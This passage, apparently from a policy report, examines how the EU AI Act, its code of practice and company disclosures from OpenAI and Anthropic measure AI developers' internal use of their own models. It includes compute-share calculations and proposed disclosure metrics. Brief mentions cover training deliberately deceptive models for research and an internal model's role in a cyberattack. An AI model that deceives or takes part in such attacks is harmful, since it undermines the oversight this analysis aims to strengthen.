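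The Act does not define scientific research, although Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, training a deliberately deceptive model to study deception would be scientific, and finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

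The analogy is imperfect. Physicists at CERN do pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A discovery about how models learn may also be used in the next product. Even so, a broad definition of "scientific" would not help a developer whose model also does commercial work.

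A developer might have a better chance of an exemption if it builds a dedicated research agent around a general-purpose model. Pistillo notes that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", which leaves open whether the agent could be exempt when the model inside it is not. If it could, the agent would no longer bring the model into scope through Recital 97.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion covers work that people do on a model, so if an agent already in service helps to train its successor, the successor's training may be exempt, but the agent's own work is not.

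It is hard to decide when testing ends. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, summarises the argument by placing experiments, pre-training and post-training all outside the Act. Pistillo's chapter is more cautious and leaves open whether the exclusion covers all these stages. It quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6. Late in training, the company gave its staff several versions of the model for provisional use and evaluation, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on", so no obvious date separates testing from service.

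Article 3(63) may give developers their best argument that in-house models are exempt. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used solely for those purposes, but the article does not. A developer could therefore claim that a model it uses only for AI research is not yet legally a general-purpose model. The rebuttal again depends on Recital 97, under which the model reached the market when the research agent went into service.

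### Internal use outside the EU

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says the Act applies to organisations inside and outside the EU that bring AI to the EU market, put it into service there or use it there. The Act's definitions of bringing AI to market and putting it into service both refer to the EU. Neither seems to cover a developer in San Francisco whose American staff use an unreleased model on American servers, because that developer supplies nothing in the EU.

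Giving a few European employees access to the model could bring it into scope. If so, the developer could choose whether the rules apply by giving or denying a small office in Paris access to it.

Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an AI research agent abroad and shares the results with its European staff. But the provision mentions only systems. Recital 97 applies when a developer puts a system into service or makes it available on the market, and using a system's output in Europe may not count as either. The Act might therefore cover the agent without imposing the duties for models on its developer.

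The gap is smaller for models that the developer also sells in the EU. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model, including versions used only internally. The model's lifecycle starts with that run, and the duty to manage systemic risk lasts for the whole lifecycle, so a model on sale in the EU remains covered while engineers in California use it.

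The legal dispute is over whether internal use in the EU counts as placing a model on the market. If a model never goes on sale, the answer determines whether the company must report to the AI Office at all. If the model will eventually go on sale, the answer mostly affects when the first report is due. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. If internal use counts, the first report is due that much sooner.

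### What the model report contains about use

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* commits signatories that develop systemic-risk models to giving the AI Office a model report by the time they place a model on the market.

Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the developer has used the model and expects it to be used, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This requirement has no geographic limit, and it comes closer to addressing internal use itself than anything in the state laws, which concern only the risks of that use. Measure 7.3 also requires a high-level description of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

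A developer can satisfy Measure 7.1 with a description that contains no numbers. It could write that its engineers use the model for coding, that its researchers use it to generate training data, and that it grades other models' answers. This could be true whether internal use made up 1% of the model's inference or 60%. The AI Office might press for more, since the code requires detail in proportion to risk, and a company that has handed most of its research to a model arguably owes a fuller account. But the code doesn't specify a unit for reporting the amount of internal use.

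Measure 7.6 mentions inference compute but does not require developers to report how much they use. Developers must update the report when they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, perhaps because of an "increase in inference compute". The phrase most naturally refers to the computing power a model can use on a task, since more of it often lets a model solve harder problems.

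If a developer lets its research agent use four times as much computing power on each problem, the agent may become more capable, and the developer may have to update its report. If the developer instead gives the unchanged agent four times as many problems, internal inference also quadruples, but the agent's ability on each problem stays the same. Measure 7.6 lists a material change in a model's use as a separate ground for an update, which might cover the larger workload, but only if the extra work undermined the safety case. The developer would not have to state how much inference it ran in either situation.

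The regular updates have similar gaps. A developer must send a new report at least every six months, but only for models that are among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. A company could therefore start using an older model for most of its data filtering without the model appearing in a new report.

The chapter requires each developer to set trigger points for quick evaluations during a model's life and to explain them in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted. The code lists inference compute among the possible triggers, along with time, training compute and user access. As in California, a developer would have to track inference compute only if it wrote an amount of it into its framework.

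Kwon and Casper argue that for internal-only systems, EU regulators will mainly see this framework, because the model report is due only when a developer places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their own view that Recital 97 brings most working internal models into scope. The recital does this by treating those models as placed on the market, and the code adopts the Act's definitions, so a model report should be due as well. Their prediction may still prove right if developers read the reporting duty more narrowly and nobody challenges them.

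If the AI Office accepts that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may also submit an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the description of use. Developers publish only a summary, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

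The EU's incident rules cover more than California's. Developers who sign the chapter must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model played a role, even if nobody was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify, so the AI Office could learn which internal model took part and what led up to the attack, but it would not learn how many hours the same model had worked without incident.

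### The figures in the Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), a different part of the code, covers technical records. Its template, the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, contains far more numbers than the model report. Those on computing and energy are below.

| Item | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
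| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | Length of training and chip time used |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Operations used to train the model |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Electricity used to train the model |
| Benchmarked inference compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Operations needed for one defined task |

Only the last item concerns inference. The developer chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens on a stated set of chips, and reports how many operations it takes. This figure doesn't measure how much the model is used.

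The figure would still be useful to someone who knew how many tokens the developer had generated, but the form has no field for that number. If 100,000 tokens take 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP, each token takes about 5 × 10^12. A developer that generated 10 trillion tokens internally in a month would then have used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

The form shows that developers can report chip time. One of its examples gives training time as 200,000 days on Nvidia H100 chips, or 4.8 million accelerator-hours. A field for internal inference could use the same unit.

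The training compute figure may already include a little internal inference. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data for it, including data they discarded. If a model wrote 100 samples and the developer kept the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for tests and failed experiments is excluded. The form lets developers describe their own method of measuring training compute, but many will probably follow the same rule.

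Nobody could work out from the total how much compute went into the inference that generated synthetic data. Suppose training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of it for synthetic data. The form would show only the total, and the guidelines allow that total to be off by 30%, which is more than the synthetic-data portion.

Automated research makes it less clear which computing counts toward a model's training total. The guidelines exclude computing that improves a model only through lessons that people learn, such as exploratory research into better training methods. They do not address cases in which an AI agent runs the experiments and learns the lesson. Their general rule counts all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, so on a literal reading some of the agent's computing would count toward its successor's total, but two developers could easily interpret this differently.

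The energy figure has a similar limit. *Energy and resource efficiency*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act's technical documentation covers models' energy consumption, which developers may estimate from their computing resources. But the form covers only the energy used for training, and it has no field for compute allocation.

Few people will see even these figures. The AI Office gets them only if it asks, and it must state its legal basis and purpose and request only the items it strictly needs. National authorities request them through the AI Office and get training compute only to the nearest power of ten. Businesses that build products on the model automatically receive some parts of the form, but not the compute or energy figures. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

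### Who signed, and what the others owe

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which commits it to producing model reports but not to completing the Model Documentation Form. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

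A company that has not signed the code must still obey the Act and show the AI Office by other means that it meets its obligations. The guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the code point by point. But it has not committed to describing its use of a model to develop other models, because that commitment is in Measure 7.1 of the code.

The Commission expects to send companies that don't sign the code more requests for information and for access to their models, since it will know less about how they comply. It will mostly check whether signatories follow the code, and it may count their efforts in their favour when it sets a fine. A non-signatory could therefore face more precise questions about internal use than a signatory that has filed a vague description.

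### What the AI Office could ask for

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can request information under Article 91, evaluate models, order safeguards or a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

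The power to request information matters most for measurement because it is not limited to the form's fields. In the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a web edition of that part of the code, signatories promise to supply any additional information the AI Office needs for its tasks. The table compares such a request with the two standard documents against the five requirements for a usable measure.

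| Requirement | Model report | Model Documentation Form | Request under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Signatories of the Transparency chapter | Any covered developer that the Commission selects |
| Which use counts | All use, described in words | None, apart from one benchmark task | Whatever the request specifies, if the AI Office needs it |
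| Unit and period | None; six-monthly updates for top models, with exceptions | FLOP, chip time and energy for training only | The request could set both |
| Total for comparison | None | None | The request could include it |
| Who sees the result | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | AI Office on request; partial access for others | The Commission, in confidence |

The AI Office could ask a developer how many accelerator-hours of inference it ran on a particular model from July to September, and how many of those hours were for its own staff and automated systems. It would have good reason to ask, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by how far harm can spread.

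A developer might reply that the model report already explains the risk and that exact hours are a trade secret. The trade-secret objection is weak if the request is confidential, since the Commission must protect business secrets. A demand for the company's whole compute allocation would be harder to defend, because the Act regulates individual models and much of that computing may be unrelated to any model in scope. The AI Office could add up the answers for each model, but the total would leave out small in-house models that fall under the exception in Recital 97, copies of open-weight models that others run, and military use, which the Act exempts.

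Kwon and Casper raise the more basic problem that a regulator can request details only if it knows what to ask about. The AI Office can work from model reports for models on sale, but it would depend on the developer to disclose a model that has never left the company. The Act does require developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which can happen before training ends. But the guidelines discuss this duty for models that a developer intends to place on the market. A developer that plans to keep a model in-house, and believes the Act doesn't cover such models, would conclude that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

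Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether the AI Office has requested information from a company, because the Commission must keep the data it collects confidential and the company has little reason to announce the request.

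## What companies publish about their own AI use

Anyone without access to the confidential reports has to rely on what companies choose to publish. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures on their internal use, and some of their financial records became public. OpenAI's figures show its researchers' use of AI agents grew very quickly. Neither company's figures give internal use as a share of all inference, although Anthropic's allow a rough guess.

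### Statements in system cards and risk reports

System cards are a natural place to look for information on internal use, because a developer's staff have often used a model before its release.

The passage on Claude Opus 4.6 that Pistillo quotes shows that use among Anthropic's staff rose before the release, but not by how much. The number of users could have gone from 20 to 200 or from 200 to 2,000, and each could have asked a few questions a day or kept agents running overnight. Risk reports, like the confidential summaries that the states require, can also describe internal use in detail without giving the amount.

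### OpenAI's studies of its own researchers

In 2026, OpenAI published two studies of how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code with little supervision. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* came out on 6 September, and its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. The November study covers inputs to research, such as agent use and its cost relative to human labour; researchers' activity and views; and outputs, such as experiments and lines of code changed.

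Both studies value agent use at API list prices, the prices an outside customer would pay for the same work. The table compares the September study's figures with the November study's figures for October, as reported by the newsletter The Rundown AI in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
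| Agents' running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per workday of human labour | 5.7 per researcher per day |

The dollar figure roughly quadrupled in about two months, which fits the trend Emberson found for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Running time rose by only about 84%. Researchers may have switched to more expensive models, or their agents may have produced more tokens per hour. The dollar figure is also a median, while the running time is an average, so a change among the heaviest users could move the average without moving the median. A figure in accelerator-hours would help show how much of the increase came from more computing.

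The November study also estimates how often agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. These rates measure how well the agents work and don't depend on the number of tasks.

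OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what the agents were worth to them. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that people other than customers also value the models highly, but the survey didn't measure how much computing the agents use.

### A glimpse of OpenAI's compute allocation

The September study contains some information on how OpenAI allocated computing power. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning jobs OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the Astra decline.

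These percentages are enough to work out Astra's share before the restrictions. If Astra-class models had A units of computing power and the other models had B, then:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

This makes B about 2.9 times A, so Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total. By the same calculation, their share fell to about 11% a week later.

Readers can therefore use a few percentages to calculate a share that a company did not state. But the calculation covers only one kind of work, in which inference and training are hard to separate, and it can't give the number of chips. OpenAI published the percentages to show that researchers find other uses for computing power when safety rules restrict one model.

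### Why $600 million is not an estimate of internal compute

It is tempting to multiply the October figure into an annual total. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers who each used $2,400 of AI a day for 250 days, the total would be:

1,000 × $2,400 × 250 = $600 million

This calculation uses the median as if it were the mean, but the median doesn't depend on how much the heaviest users consume. In mid-August, the median researcher used about $600 a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. If both figures describe the same group, the top tenth of researchers added at least $700 to the mean, and the next 40%, who used at least $600 each, added at least another $240. The mean was therefore at least $940, more than one and a half times the median, even if the bottom half used nothing.

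Use was still very uneven in the autumn. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. If 50 of the 1,000 researchers used $23,000 a day and the rest used $2,400, the median would stay the same, but the annual total would rise from $600 million to about $858 million.

The headcount of 1,000 and the 250 days are both assumptions. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so a guess based on job titles could be far too low. Agents can work at weekends, so 250 days may be too few. October's rate also did not apply all year. At August's median of about $600 a day, the same 1,000 people would use $150 million in 250 days.

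List price also differs from cost, since an API price normally includes a profit margin. Large customers may pay less than the list price. If computing cost OpenAI 60% of the list price, the $600 million would represent $360 million in computing costs. A price cut would lower the dollar figure even if researchers ran the same jobs.

The calculation's biggest omission is probably work that researchers don't start through a coding agent, which could include generating synthetic data, grading other models' answers and producing answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says its metrics cover most but not all use of coding agents, and it doesn't give a comparable figure for this other work. Staff outside the research organisation also use the agents. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June the top 1% of the company's daily users regularly ran its coding agent, Codex,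 for more than 60 hours a day across several parallel agents.

### Anthropic's share of research compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September, comes closer to reporting a share of computing power. It covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the release came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic argued that compute is one of the easiest inputs to verify and could be important if companies agree to slow down.

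Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The 12% figure has a stated period and denominator, which makes it more useful for measuring internal use than OpenAI's dollar figures. But the denominator is R&D compute, so it leaves out everything Anthropic runs for customers.

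Anthropic has also used other measures of how much of its work AI does. The table shows how widely they differ.

| Share | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | Internal code written by AI | When Amodei made the statement |
| 26% | AI R&D work led by Claude, weighted by human working time | August 2026 |
| About 12% | AI R&D compute used for AI-driven work | 13–20 July 2026 |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. An agent can write most of the code while people direct the work, so AI's share of the code can be higher than the share of work it leads. Training runs and experiments can occupy thousands of chips but need little human time, so AI-driven work can account for a smaller share of compute than of working time. A journalist could truthfully cite any of the three figures as the share of Anthropic's own work done with AI.

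The Rundown AI notes that the 26% figure also depends partly on ratings generated by Claude. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. A small change in the definition of a broad prompt could change the figure considerably, even if people worked exactly as before.

### What company accounts divide

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose much more about their finances than private companies do. Anthropic came under those rules when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post.

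Companies group costs by business purpose in their accounts, so the costs of internal AI use can be split across several categories. Cost of revenue covers what a company spends to serve its customers, and research and development covers work on future products. An internal agent that writes research code would normally fall under research, alongside training and experiments. One that repairs the servers customers rely on could fall under cost of revenue, and one that drafts emails for the sales team would probably count as a selling expense.

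Even a filing that cleanly divided compute costs between research and customers would therefore not show how much was spent on internal use. Anthropic's single total for compute and infrastructure spending shows even less.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That total doesn't show how much of the computing Anthropic will use internally. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is AI that improves its own successors, and Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, the amount of internal use matters to investors as well as regulators, and shareholders could reasonably ask Anthropic to disclose it.

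OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, not a company filing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a series by capefearadvisors on Anthropic's finances, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. This breakdown by supplier doesn't show whether OpenAI used Microsoft's chips to answer customers, train models or run agents for its own staff.

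Suppliers' filings have the same limitation. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that this company is very likely OpenAI. If so, the filing shows that OpenAI uses a great many chips but not what it uses them for.

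An AI company's reported revenue can also change when use of its models does not. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded as revenue only 20% of what customers paid for its models through Microsoft's cloud. After the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving any share of those sales. A firm that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud as much as before now adds nothing to OpenAI's revenue. An analyst who estimated customers' use from revenue alone would wrongly conclude that customers' use had fallen and that OpenAI's internal use had become a larger share of the total.

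### What independent estimates add

Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute start with totals. To convert OpenAI's disclosed electrical power into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, with a short delay for installation.

A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the first method's 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, it gives about 506,000, nearly a third more than the first method's 384,000. Outsiders can therefore estimate the total fairly well, though less reliably for earlier years.

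The total for Anthropic is less certain. Its main source is a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI has reason to slant its estimate of a rival. Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Both comparisons can be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, and Epoch AI widens its error range to account for this uncertainty.

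Dividing the totals by purpose is harder. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The roughly even split in the estimate for 2025 could mean that customers' use grew faster than research. To draw that conclusion, an analyst would need to know that both estimates sorted spending the same way.

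Epoch AI's estimate of $2.7 billion for inference is about 40% of Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion in cloud spending for 2025, which leaves roughly $4.1 billion for research and training. Anthropic also paid cloud companies about $360 million as their share of sales. If the $2.7 billion included that payment, computing for customers would have cost only about $2.34 billion, or 34% of cloud spending. The calculated share for customers therefore depends on how accountants recorded the payment, even though the actual use of the chips is the same either way.

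If internal use outside research was small, internal use made up somewhere between close to zero and about 60% of Anthropic's inference in 2025, depending on how much of the research portion was inference. The accounts alone are not enough to narrow this range.

Under some assumptions, Anthropic's figure of 12% for the AI-driven share of its research compute greatly narrows the estimate of how much of its inference is internal. Suppose that research still took 60% of the company's compute in July 2026, that customers took the other 40%, and that all the AI-driven work was inference. AI-driven research would then take 7.2% of total compute, and the internal share of inference would be about 15%. If research took only 40% and customers 60%, the internal share would be about 7%. Both results combine a 12% figure for one week with guesses about the split between research and customers, and they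 leave out other internal inference, such as data generation that Anthropic might not count as AI-driven research. The estimate would be much better if Anthropic also published research's share of total compute for that week.

Less information is available for a similar calculation for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. All three get computing power from a parent company that also uses AI chips for other work. Epoch AI tries to exclude core business activities such as choosing advertisements, but says it doesn't know how much of Google DeepMind's research supports them. If an agent at Google improves both the next Gemini model and the advertising system, it is unclear how much of its work belongs to the AI developer and how much to the rest of the company.

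Even a precise figure for OpenAI's internal share would cover little of the world's AI use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the company used about 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

### How far to rely on voluntary figures

The published figures are good evidence that the leading companies use their own models heavily. They also support limited comparisons over time. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use at list prices in both August and October, so the large increase is probably real, even if part of it reflects more expensive models. The figures are much weaker evidence of the exact size of internal use or which company uses its models more.

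It is hard to tell whether selective reporting would make the figures too high or too low, so readers can't correct for it. A company has reason to publish high numbers for AI's contribution to research if it wants to impress investors, and low ones if it wants to avoid new regulation. Anthropic wants both investors and a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI wants to show progress towards an automated researcher while reassuring the public that people remain in charge.

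Confidentiality limits even friendly outside scrutiny. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. That concern is legitimate, but it could also justify withholding compute allocation, the figure that would help outsiders most.

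Companies can also change their definitions between publications. OpenAI writes that its measurement is preliminary and that it will revise its approach to transparency as its methods improve. A company that changes its methods should also recalculate its old figures, or readers will mistake a change in counting for a change in use. For example, if OpenAI began to include synthetic data generation in its usage figures, reported use could double while its chips did the same work as before.

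Companies can also stop publishing whenever they like. OpenAI says it will keep reporting its progress towards AI that improves itself even without a legal duty, but it also argues that the law should require it and other companies to do so. A requirement would matter most when the figures became embarrassing, because companies would then have the strongest reason to stop volunteering them.

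## Proposed figures for internal use

Because companies choose what to publish about their own use of AI, researchers have proposed lists of what every developer should report. Charnock and colleagues wrote one for models that developers use internally, and Chan and colleagues wrote one for the automation of AI research. Both lists include a figure for computing power, but only Chan and colleagues' figure would let an outsider compare internal use with customers' use. It would still miss some internal inference.

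### What counts as an internally deployed model

Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment as the use of a model for "privileged tasks", which materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. A model that only drafts emails for the marketing team doesn't qualify, but a model sold to the public does if engineers also use it to change the code that trains its successor.

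They chose this definition because outsiders have the same reasons to ask about a model's autonomy and safeguards whether or not the public can buy it. They call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models". These carry some risks of their own, since outsiders may struggle to judge what someone could do with a stolen model.

The disclosures they propose fall into four categories.

| Category | What a developer would disclose |
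|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and differ from them in ability; scores on benchmarks for AI research; the share of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models |
| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards, stress tests of those safeguards, and results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
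| Governance | Forbidden uses, rules for staff, responses to worrying behaviour, reviews of practice, and roughly how many employees have access |

The usage category doesn't include the amount of use. The number of employees with access is a poor substitute because one employee can run many agents. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once and how long each had lasted, but gave those questions a lower priority.

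The only compute figure is in the capabilities category because a company that uses a lot of inference compute on its internal models may have in-house abilities that can't be seen from its public models.

### What the compute figure divides

The proposed figure is a fraction:

inference on internally deployed models / all internal inference

A developer would average the figure over the month before publication. Charnock and colleagues want a report at least every 90 days, so the average could cover as little as a third of the time between reports.

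Because the fraction leaves out customers' use, very different companies could publish the same figure of 75%. The internally deployed models would account for 15% of all the company's inference if customers used four times as much as the company does internally, but 50% if customers used only half as much.

A second number would fix this. If r is the amount of customers' inference for each unit of internal inference, then:

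internal share of inference = 1 / (1 + r)

To calculate r, a developer has to total its customers' inference in the same unit and for the same month as its internal inference. It could then publish the ratio and keep both totals private.

The numerator also needs a clearer definition. Charnock and colleagues compare internally deployed models with all others in their table of disclosures, but with public models in the text. By their own definition, a model can be both internally deployed and public. Suppose a company uses 40% of its internal inference on an unreleased research model, 50% on a released model for research code, and 10% on the same released model for office emails. The figure is 40% if only unreleased models count, 90% if privileged tasks such as research code also count, and 100% if all internal work by any internally deployed model counts. Counting by task fits their definition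 best, but it requires the company to classify its jobs as well as its models.

### Why it is not a priority

Charnock and colleagues recognise that disclosure has costs, so they pick out four items that they think would bring significant benefits with little burden or risk. Developers would describe:

- the worrying behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond;
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones;
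- the safeguards on internal models;
- the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews, and the methods of review.

They argue that developers already produce much of this information for other purposes. Signatories of the EU code must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, Anthropic promises in its safety policy to produce risk reports on internal models that may be riskier than its public ones, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents.

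The compute figure is not among the four priorities. It would probably fail the low-risk test, since Charnock and colleagues warn elsewhere that it could expose a company's research strategy and push rivals to race. Their ranking is reasonable for safety, because a regulator can do more with a description of weak safeguards than with a percentage of inference. But a company that followed all four priorities would need to publish only one percentage, a measure of human review.

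### Measures of research automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Many concern what models can do or how well people oversee them. The four below are the most relevant to how much AI is used.

| Figure | What it measures | Who has the data | What could move it without a change in automation |
|---|---|---|---|
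| Compute distribution | FLOP used for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment | The teams that manage the company's chips | More efficient models; a change in customers' demand |
| Capital share | R&D compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | The finance department | Chip prices; a large training run; wasted computing |
| Researchers' time | The percentage of working time spent on each activity | The company, once it installs tracking software | New priorities; a different mix of staff |
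| Headcount | The number and seniority of researchers in each team | The personnel department | Funding; the job market; a change of strategy |

The capital share should rise as AI takes over work from people, because spending moves from salaries to computing. But it can also rise while people keep doing all the same work. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on other research costs, which gives a capital share of 60%. If its compute spending quadruples and its other costs double, the share rises to 75%, even if researchers use all the added compute for training runs they designed themselves. Growth this fast is realistic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

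Published accounts allow rough comparisons between companies, but the results depend heavily on which expenses the denominator includes. Epoch AI has compiled spending figures for Anthropic in 2025 and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, for parts of that year. The second column below excludes inference costs from total expenses, which brings the calculation closer to the capital share of research.

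| Company | R&D compute as a share of all expenses | The same, without inference costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42% | 59% |
| MiniMax | 45% | 51% |
| Z.ai | 59% | 60% |

Anthropic looks the least automated of the three in the first column, far behind Z.ai, but nearly matches Z.ai in the second. Its first figure is low mainly because it serves many customers, while Z.ai spent only $9 million on inference in half a year. Both columns include the salaries of people who do no research, so neither is a true capital share.

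Data on how researchers spend their time is harder to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses an AI model to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. The company would report the mean and median percentage of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code to directing agents would be good evidence of automation, but the percentages would also change if the company reassigned people from research to a product launch.

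Working time is also a poor measure of inference. A researcher might spend half an hour each morning instructing one agent this year and 20 agents next year. The timesheet would look the same while inference rose twentyfold.

A company's research headcount could rise as its agents take on more work. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because people will still do the tasks that limit overall progress.

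Compute distribution is the most useful of these metrics for measuring internal use, because it includes both internal inference and external deployment. It would supply the denominator that Charnock and colleagues' figure lacks. A company could still misclassify some of its computing, since the categories follow the stages of research, and several of those stages include inference. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of compute as follows:

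| Category | Units |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and mid-training | 25 |
| Post-training | 15 |
| Evaluation | 5 |
| Experiments | 25 |
| Internal inference | 5 |
| External deployment | 25 |

Dividing internal inference by the sum of internal inference and external deployment gives an internal share of 17%. But evaluation and the reinforcement learning in post-training also involve inference. If all the evaluation and 10 of the 15 post-training units were inference, internal inference would total 20 units and its share would be 44%. The developer needs to report how much of each category is inference, or at least which categories contain it.

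Anthropic's stock-market filing shows how much even a coarse split of compute between research and customers can help. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 is estimated to have gone to serving customers, and that most of the rest went to research. If customers took 30% of compute and research took 70%, Anthropic's figure of 12% for AI-driven work in July would put that work at about 22% of its inference. The earlier guess of a 40/60 split gave 15%.

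Researchers who study automation have not treated this split as urgent. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Its list of indicators includes how companies divide R&D spending among staff, AI agents, synthetic data, compute and other items, but this is not among the indicators marked as especially valuable or especially easy to collect. The size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI is marked as especially valuable. That preference makes sense for people who want early warning of rapid AI progress, since one agent that can run a whole research project may matter more than a large number of agents doing minor tasks.

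### How the unit changes the ranking

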